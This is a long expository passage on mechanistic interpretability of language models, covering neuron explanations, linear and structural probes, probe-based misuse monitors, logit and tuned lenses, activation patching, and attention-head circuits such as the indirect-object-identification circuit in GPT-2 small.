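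For a given coordinate, the team picked the ten sentences with the highest values from one collection. The top sentences for coordinate 221 followed a different pattern in each collection. The Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, which made the coordinate seem easy to interpret, but the Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and the sentences from novels had characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

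To see how common this was, two annotators noted any pattern in each set of ten sentences. They did not know whether the sentences had the highest values or were chosen at random. The team also included random directions, which mix all the coordinates.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% |
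| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

Each coordinate showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Random sets rarely contained a pattern, so the patterns were mostly real, but they did not describe what the coordinate represented in general.

Bolukbasi and colleagues identified several causes. The four collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region for each collection. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others.

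BERT's coordinates did no better than random directions, as one would expect from the rotation argument. In AlexNet, however, neurons had matched far more concepts than random mixtures of neurons. The two experiments used different measures, but AlexNet's neurons, unlike BERT's coordinates, come after a nonlinearity. The BERT result is therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons, which the team did not test.

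The researchers did find some directions with a more stable meaning. They sorted the sentences by their value on each coordinate, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs passed, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four collections, still far more than expected by chance. The researchers recommended testing every interpretation on several collections of text.

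### Explanations written by GPT-4

Even with good examples, people could not interpret hundreds of thousands of neurons themselves. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to interpret all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the three-step procedure.

The first step was to explain the neuron. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and selected the 20 that activated the neuron most. GPT-4 received excerpts with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

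In the second step, simulation, GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a new text, on a scale from 0 to 10.

The third step is to score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means the prediction is no help. Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "She wore red and pink" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A simulator given the description "the word 'red'" might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which scores 0.97. If the description were "words for colours", it might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10, which scores 0.79.

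According to OpenAI's blog post of the same title, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the team's most generous measure. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models.

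### What a low score can mean

A neuron may score low because it has no short description. It may be polysemantic, which most researchers at the time attributed to superposition. Bills and colleagues found some support for looking beyond single neurons. In one layer, they started from random directions and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the score of GPT-4's descriptions. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the directions were optimized for high scores and the neurons were not.

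The low scores may also be partly due to GPT-4. Its descriptions were worse than those written by people, and scores improved when a more capable model wrote the descriptions or when GPT-4 revised its own after looking for counterexamples. The researchers also found interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to explain. Even a correct description can score badly if the simulator applies it poorly, and GPT-4 was also worse than people at this step.

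Finally, the test may be poor because many neurons activate so rarely that five random excerpts may contain no activation to predict. The team therefore also calculated scores on a mix of five random excerpts and five that strongly activate the neuron. This reduces the problem but gives extra weight to the strongest activations, where a neuron may look simpler than it is.

A high score was not reliable either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description, placed these in sentences, and found that the neuron was active in 64% of cases. Only 50% of the inputs that activated a neuron fitted its description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on a "Wednesday" but not on a "Thursday".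 Among the 300, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate.

Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is half wrong, but the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is about 0.5%.

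They then tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. For a neuron described as responding to years, they gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed to match. Across such tests, they found little or no causal effect. Single neurons might still contribute to these answers, since changing one neuron would have little effect if the model spread the year over many. But the descriptions did not reliably predict the effect of editing a neuron.

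### Obstacles in the design and obstacles in the tools

Some of these difficulties come from text and transformers themselves, so better tools would not remove them. Words are discrete in every language model, including the recurrent ones with interpretable cells. Attention moves information between positions, so a method applied to one position at a time misses part of the computation. The residual stream's coordinates have no built-in meaning, so researchers must find suitable directions in it before they can interpret it.

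None of this rules out readable MLP neurons. Their axes matter to the computation, as they do in image classifiers, and the 2023 evidence against them depended heavily on the tools used. Bills and colleagues could raise their scores by using a better explainer or by training models with a different nonlinearity, which suggests that the results depended partly on the networks they studied. Cost was also a temporary obstacle. The research group EleutherAI later estimated that labeling 1.5 million units would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own procedure, which used an open model.

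At the time, many researchers concluded that they needed units other than neurons. That conclusion is now in dispute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as the units of sparse autoencoders, which researchers had built to replace neurons.

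## Probes and lenses for reading information out of a layer

A layer may represent a property across many neurons, so reading the neurons one at a time can miss it. From 2016, many researchers instead studied what a whole layer contains. Probes test a layer for a property the researcher has chosen. Lenses, which followed in 2020, translate a layer's activations into words.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a small classifier to each layer of an image network. A linear probe computes

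f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the layer's activation vector and W and b are the probe's own weights. Wh + b gives one score per label, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With only two labels, a single score is enough. Suppose a layer's activations are 2 and 1, and a probe for French text has the weights 1.5 and −1, with b = −0.5. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which converts to a probability of 82% that the text is French.

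To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records h for each, and adjusts W and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

In ResNet-50, a classifier with 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step in between. The later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the pixels do, but they hold it in a form that a weighted sum can use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's code. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

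Probes could also reveal faults in a network. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed layers.

They also found that in a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, with random weights, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. A probe can therefore do well on a layer that has learned nothing.

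### Syntax trees in the distances between words

Language researchers used probes to look for grammar. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about one such probe, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The tree links "chef" directly to "was", since the chef is out of food. "Store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree.

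Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the distances between a model's word vectors match these distances in the tree. Word vectors hold much besides syntax, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B, which can pick out the relevant part of the space:

squared distance between words i and j = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Hewitt and Manning trained B on sentences that people had parsed, to bring this number as close as possible to the number of links between the two words. They found that squared distances worked better than plain ones. This may be because four steps of length 1, each at right angles to the others, end at a squared distance of 4 from the start.

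They turned the distances into a tree by connecting all the words of a sentence with the shortest possible total distance. For layer 15 of BERT-large, this recovered 82.5% of the links in the human parse. Linking each word to its neighbour recovered 48.9%, and the best baseline, a layer with random weights, reached 59.8%. BERT had not been trained on parse trees. The syntax also occupied few dimensions, since letting B keep more than 64 to 128 of the 1,024 did not improve the result.

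Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep-network probe would almost certainly parse better. But its results would be weaker evidence about BERT, because the probe could learn to parse by itself.

### Control tasks

Any probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the layer represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They studied probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

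They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from shortly before BERT:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes score similarly on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 neurons could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

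The layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may only make words easier to identify, which lets a probe look up each word's usual part of speech. A probe on a layer with random weights reached 96.3% accuracy.

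Researchers still use such controls, and the 2026 review by Barez and colleagues presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted these controls to activations from a model's written-out reasoning. Its probes predicted whether patching in a given activation would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than the control probes by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

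### Removing what a probe finds

Even a selective probe may find information that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from the model's activations and checking whether BERT got worse at predicting words.

They erased a property by removing the directions that probes use to detect it. Suppose a probe reads a property along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a word's activation is (2, 1). Its coordinate along that direction is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose coordinate along that direction is zero. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they kept training new probes and removing their directions until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

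Removing directions can harm a model whatever they represent. For comparison, the team therefore removed the same number of random directions. These are the results for the last layer, where BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
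| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT clearly relied on parts of speech. Probes could also find phrase boundaries, a task on which guessing would score about 59%, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret because the method removed nearly all of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage.

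The last layer may contain phrase boundaries only because earlier layers needed them. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and erased the boundaries from a middle layer, accuracy fell somewhat. Erasure removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can also remove other properties that correlate with the target. After the team erased parts of speech from an early layer, later layers could often recover most of the information.

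### Probes as monitors

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe finds, or whether the probe has learned part of the task itself. A company that wants to catch users planning cyberattacks, for example, needs a probe that detects them reliably. Probes add little cost because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost.

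Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as heavily as ten missed attacks. Their chosen probe had an error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% when Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the requests itself, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the probe for most requests and sending the roughly 8% with inconclusive probe scores to the language model seemed to give a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

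The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request in hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code barely changes the result. It missed 99% of such attacks. The chosen probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, and it missed 3%. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

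Probes used alone have usually been less accurate than language models used as monitors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a small recurrent probe trained at the AI company Reflection AI on its model Beam. The probe carries a memory from token to token and can raise an alarm in the middle of an answer. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. The team set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate sample would trigger it. Running the probe on an extra GPU slowed Beam's output by 0.6%.

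### The logit lens

Lenses need no labelled examples from people. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the first one, the logit lens, to the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. It takes the model's final output step, a normalisation followed by multiplication by a weight matrix W_U, and applies it to the vector h from an earlier layer:

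logit lens(h) = Norm(h) × W_U

The result is what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing to the stream.

In one example, GPT-2 XL processed a description of GPT-3 that broke off at "an aut". In some of the earlier layers, the lens's top token was "oreceptor", which would form the neuroscience term "autoreceptor". In later layers it was "oregressive", the correct continuation. More generally, the first layers often produced nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the rest refined the prediction.

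A transformer's design doesn't guarantee that the lens will work. A model could rotate its residual stream between layers and still compute the same answers, but the lens would then produce nonsense until the final layer. However, each layer adds to the same stream, which makes abrupt changes of coordinates unlikely.

Some models are nevertheless hard to read with the logit lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. The lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. By comparison, the difference between a small and a large Pythia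 model was only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues propose two main causes. Later layers may add a similar vector to the stream on every input, which the lens leaves out. Models also represent things somewhat differently from layer to layer, so W_U, which fits the last layer, can give misleading results on an earlier one.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

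tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The vector b stands in for what the later layers add on average, and A translates the earlier layer's coordinates into the last layer's. Training starts with an A and b that change nothing, then adjusts them to match the lens's probabilities as closely as possible to the model's final ones. Belrose and colleagues could train the lenses for a whole model in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model they compared, and its bias was much smaller.

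The tuned lens is a kind of probe, so it might also rely on information that the model ignores. The team found the directions that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then ablated them in the model. Directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none affected the lens strongly but the model weakly.

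They also used the lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make a model misbehave, by tracking how the predictions changed over the layers. This worked almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a simpler statistical test on the activations of one middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine.

### Labels, vocabularies and missing mechanisms

Probes can only detect properties that researchers already know to look for. *LPASS* (2025), which used probes to help detect software vulnerabilities, describes the properties that probes test for as "predefined and known in advance". Probes also require labelled examples, and Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages for a single kind of misuse.

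A lens needs no such list, but it can only output single tokens from the model's vocabulary, and no single token expresses an idea like "the user is testing me". Both lenses also predict the next token, so they can miss information that the model uses only later. The more recent Jacobian lens finds words that an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, but it is also limited to the vocabulary.

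Neither probes nor lenses explain how a layer came to hold its information. In another test, GPT-2 read a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the logit lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. An attention head may have copied it from the first occurrence, but the lens doesn't show which component put it there. Finding that out requires changing the activations of individual heads and checking whether the prediction changes.

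## Activation patching and circuits of attention heads

Only attention heads move information between positions, so many researchers from 2021 to 2023 studied language models head by head. They tested their explanations by intervening on the models.

### How a head chooses and copies

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the mathematics of an attention head to separate two calculations. One determines where the head takes information from. At each position, the head multiplies the residual stream vector x by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and by another matrix W_K to get a key. The score for moving information from position j to position i is

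score = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the query at "in" is (2, 1), and the keys at "Tower" and "The" are (1.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). The scores are 4 and 0.5. If these were the only two positions, the head would convert the scores to 97% for "Tower" and 3% for "The". Researchers say that the head attends to "Tower".

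The other calculation determines what the head copies:

contribution of position j = its fraction × W_O W_V xⱼ

W_V selects information from the vector at position j, and W_O turns it into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the OV circuit. They call the part that uses W_Q and W_K to compute the attention weights the QK circuit.

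In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, researchers could multiply the weight matrices to get two tables for each attention head. One lists how strongly the head attends from any token to any other. The other lists which next tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so they read only the largest. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied tokens.

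The tables also explained a kind of mistake. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The head copies the same information from "keep" whether the current token is "in" or "at".

### Induction heads

With two attention layers, a head can use what an earlier head has written. Elhage and colleagues found that small models mainly use this to continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the model splits the surname into "Durs" and "ley". Two heads work together to predict the second "ley":

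1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. It adds to the stream at "ley" the information that the previous token was "Durs".
2. At the second "Durs", a head in the second layer produces a query that matches keys at positions preceded by "Durs". It therefore attends to the first "ley".
3. The second head's OV circuit copies "ley", which raises its logit.

The second head is called an induction head. The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens are repeated, so it also works on random sequences that the model has never seen.

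In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked how much of a model's in-context learning comes from induction heads. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text, and measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

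The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous position, which meant an induction head no longer needed a partner in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models without MLP layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

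The evidence for large models was weaker. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the team found heads that copied repeated random sequences but could also match more abstract patterns. One attended to the corresponding words in an English sentence while the model processed its French or German translation. The team had selected these examples and had no ablations for its largest models. Other pairs of cooperating heads might form in the same period and account for part of the improvement.

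Later work has added some causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three models on an artificial sequence task. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and the one with 3 billion got much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer and found that the training time required grows with the square of the text's length.

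### Activation patching step by step

Ablating a head can show that an answer depends on it, but not which information it supplied. Activation patching can narrow this down by comparing two runs that differ in one respect. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
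2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually fails to predict "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace the activation at one position and layer with the saved clean one. The model computes everything after that as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carries information that matters for the answer. Repeating the third step for every position and layer produces a map of where this information is. A recovery score puts the results on a common scale:

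recovery = (restored − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the probability of the correct answer in that run. For a similar Space Needle prompt, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, report a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring an activation raised it to 0.462, the score would be 0.461 ÷ 0.922 = 0.5, so that activation would recover half of the lost probability.

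Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the answer gets worse. They can get the corrupted activations by adding noise or by running a second prompt, such as one with different names.

### Where a model recalls a fact, and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL recalled 1,000 facts. Corrupting the subject in the prompt lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP layers contributed up to 6.6 points and attention layers up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject, and that attention heads later move this information to the end of the prompt,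 where the model predicts the answer.

To test this, they developed ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a given subject, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to confirm that the layer stored the fact.

Hase and colleagues checked whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there more strongly, with a correlation of −0.13. At most layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the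 tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer, since an edit elsewhere would probably have worked too. They still considered causal tracing a reasonable way to study where information is during a run. But a later layer can override that information, so the best place to change an answer isn't necessarily where the model normally recalls it.

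### A circuit for choosing between two names

Causal tracing finds important locations, but describing a circuit also requires explaining how they work together. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit made up of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads for a task called indirect object identification (IOI). One of their prompts was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".

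GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

The team worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affected the two names' logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. For this they developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only on its way to a chosen target, without changing what other heads receive. The replacement came from the same sentence with three unrelated names. They sorted the heads they found into seven classes:

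| Class of heads | Where they act | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attend to "went", which also gives the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to "John" |
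| Name mover | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Together, the heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the other.

The researchers gathered separate evidence for each class of head. The three name movers gave an average of 59% of their attention to the correct name. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

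The S-inhibition heads mostly receive information about where the repeated name first appeared, rather than which name it is. When the team changed the position signal from the duplicate token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads therefore have a role here that researchers could not have predicted from the heads' usual behaviour of continuing repeated sequences.

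### Backup heads

To make sure they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they knew about. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the correct name. The team selected eight of these backup heads, four of which closely resembled the original name movers.

Researchers have suggested that dropout might cause backup heads to form. This training technique randomly switches off parts of a network, which could teach it to work without any particular part. Backup heads complicate the search for circuits, because removing one component can change what others do.

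### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. In each test, they removed heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same form but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about the grammar. Setting the outputs to zero gave noisier results.

Faithfulness here has a narrow meaning: the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model. With all the other heads removed, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

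Completeness means that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone would pass the faithfulness test but leave out half of the mechanism. To detect such omissions, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. The results were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap, they found one with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model could therefore do the task in ways that the circuit didn't include.

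Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that backups would not hide its effect. Removing the head itself then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case.

Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did, but it was easier to prove incomplete.

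The researchers also used the circuit to work out how to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. They split the prompt into two sentences and inserted another between them, such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the correct one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The team acknowledged that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

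### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described how researchers had been finding circuits. They first chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure of success. They then decided which units to study, such as heads and MLP layers, and treated the model as a graph of connections between them. Finally, they ran patching experiments to remove the connections that didn't matter.

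The team automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each connection, it replaces the activation passing through with the corresponding one from a corrupted prompt, and measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. The remaining connections form the circuit.

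For a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On the IOI task, one run found nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit, in eight minutes on a single GPU. The run missed whole classes of heads, including the negative name movers, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering the complete IOI circuit. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found the negative heads along with many that Wang and colleagues had not reported. The results also depended on the measure of success and sometimes on the order in which the algorithm tested connections.

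ACDC still has to run the model for each connection. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effect of patching every component at once. It uses the gradient, which lists how much the measure of success would change if each activation rose slightly:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient

If a head's output is (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 2) in the corrupted run, patching in the corrupted output changes it by (−2, 1). If the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output is (0.5, −0.2), the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −1.2. The researcher needs only a clean run, a corrupted run and one gradient calculation, however many components the model has. But the estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change, so it can be wrong when a large change makes later layers respond differently.

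Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with a gradient method, a close relative of attribution patching that ignores the sign of each estimate. They scored how well each method recovered the IOI circuit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. ACDC scored higher when the objective was to preserve all of the model's predictions (0.87 against 0.79), but the gradient method scored higher when the objective was the logit difference (0.84 against 0.59). The published circuits may contain errors, so a mismatch does not always mean the algorithm is wrong.

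Another drawback of using known circuits as tests is that an AI agent that appears to discover one may be repeating what it learned in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the IOI circuit when asked about it.

### Circuit analysis at 70 billion parameters

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters would not have been suitable because they chose the right letter only 25% and 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the largest version scored 68%.

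The researchers calculated each component's direct contribution to the correct letter's logit. Just 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. When they patched the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question.

Some heads attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copied it. Other heads attended to the text of the correct answer and supplied information that influenced where the first group attended. Similarly, in the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend.

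Explaining what information these "correct letter" heads use was harder. The team could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, and guessed that these dimensions represented an item's place in the list, such as "second option". If so, the same dimensions should also work with other labels. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance they were meant to explain. The heads seemed to use both an item's place in the list and the identity of its label.

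The team also had no satisfying explanation for some of the patching results. The two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when the team patched them individually. Later layers may have compensated, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

### What head circuits left out

The methods worked on a large model, but each analysis covered one task chosen in advance, and the explanation might not hold for other prompts. Lieberum and colleagues called the manual work "very labor intensive". ACDC can speed up the search for connections, but researchers must still choose the prompts and work out what each component does.

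The largest gap was the MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Wang and colleagues did not explain what these layers do in the IOI task, although GPT-2 small failed at it when they ablated every MLP layer after the first. Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP layer at a given position as a single unit, which hides what its neurons do. Causal tracing suggested that MLP layers recall facts, but did not show which of their neurons represent what.

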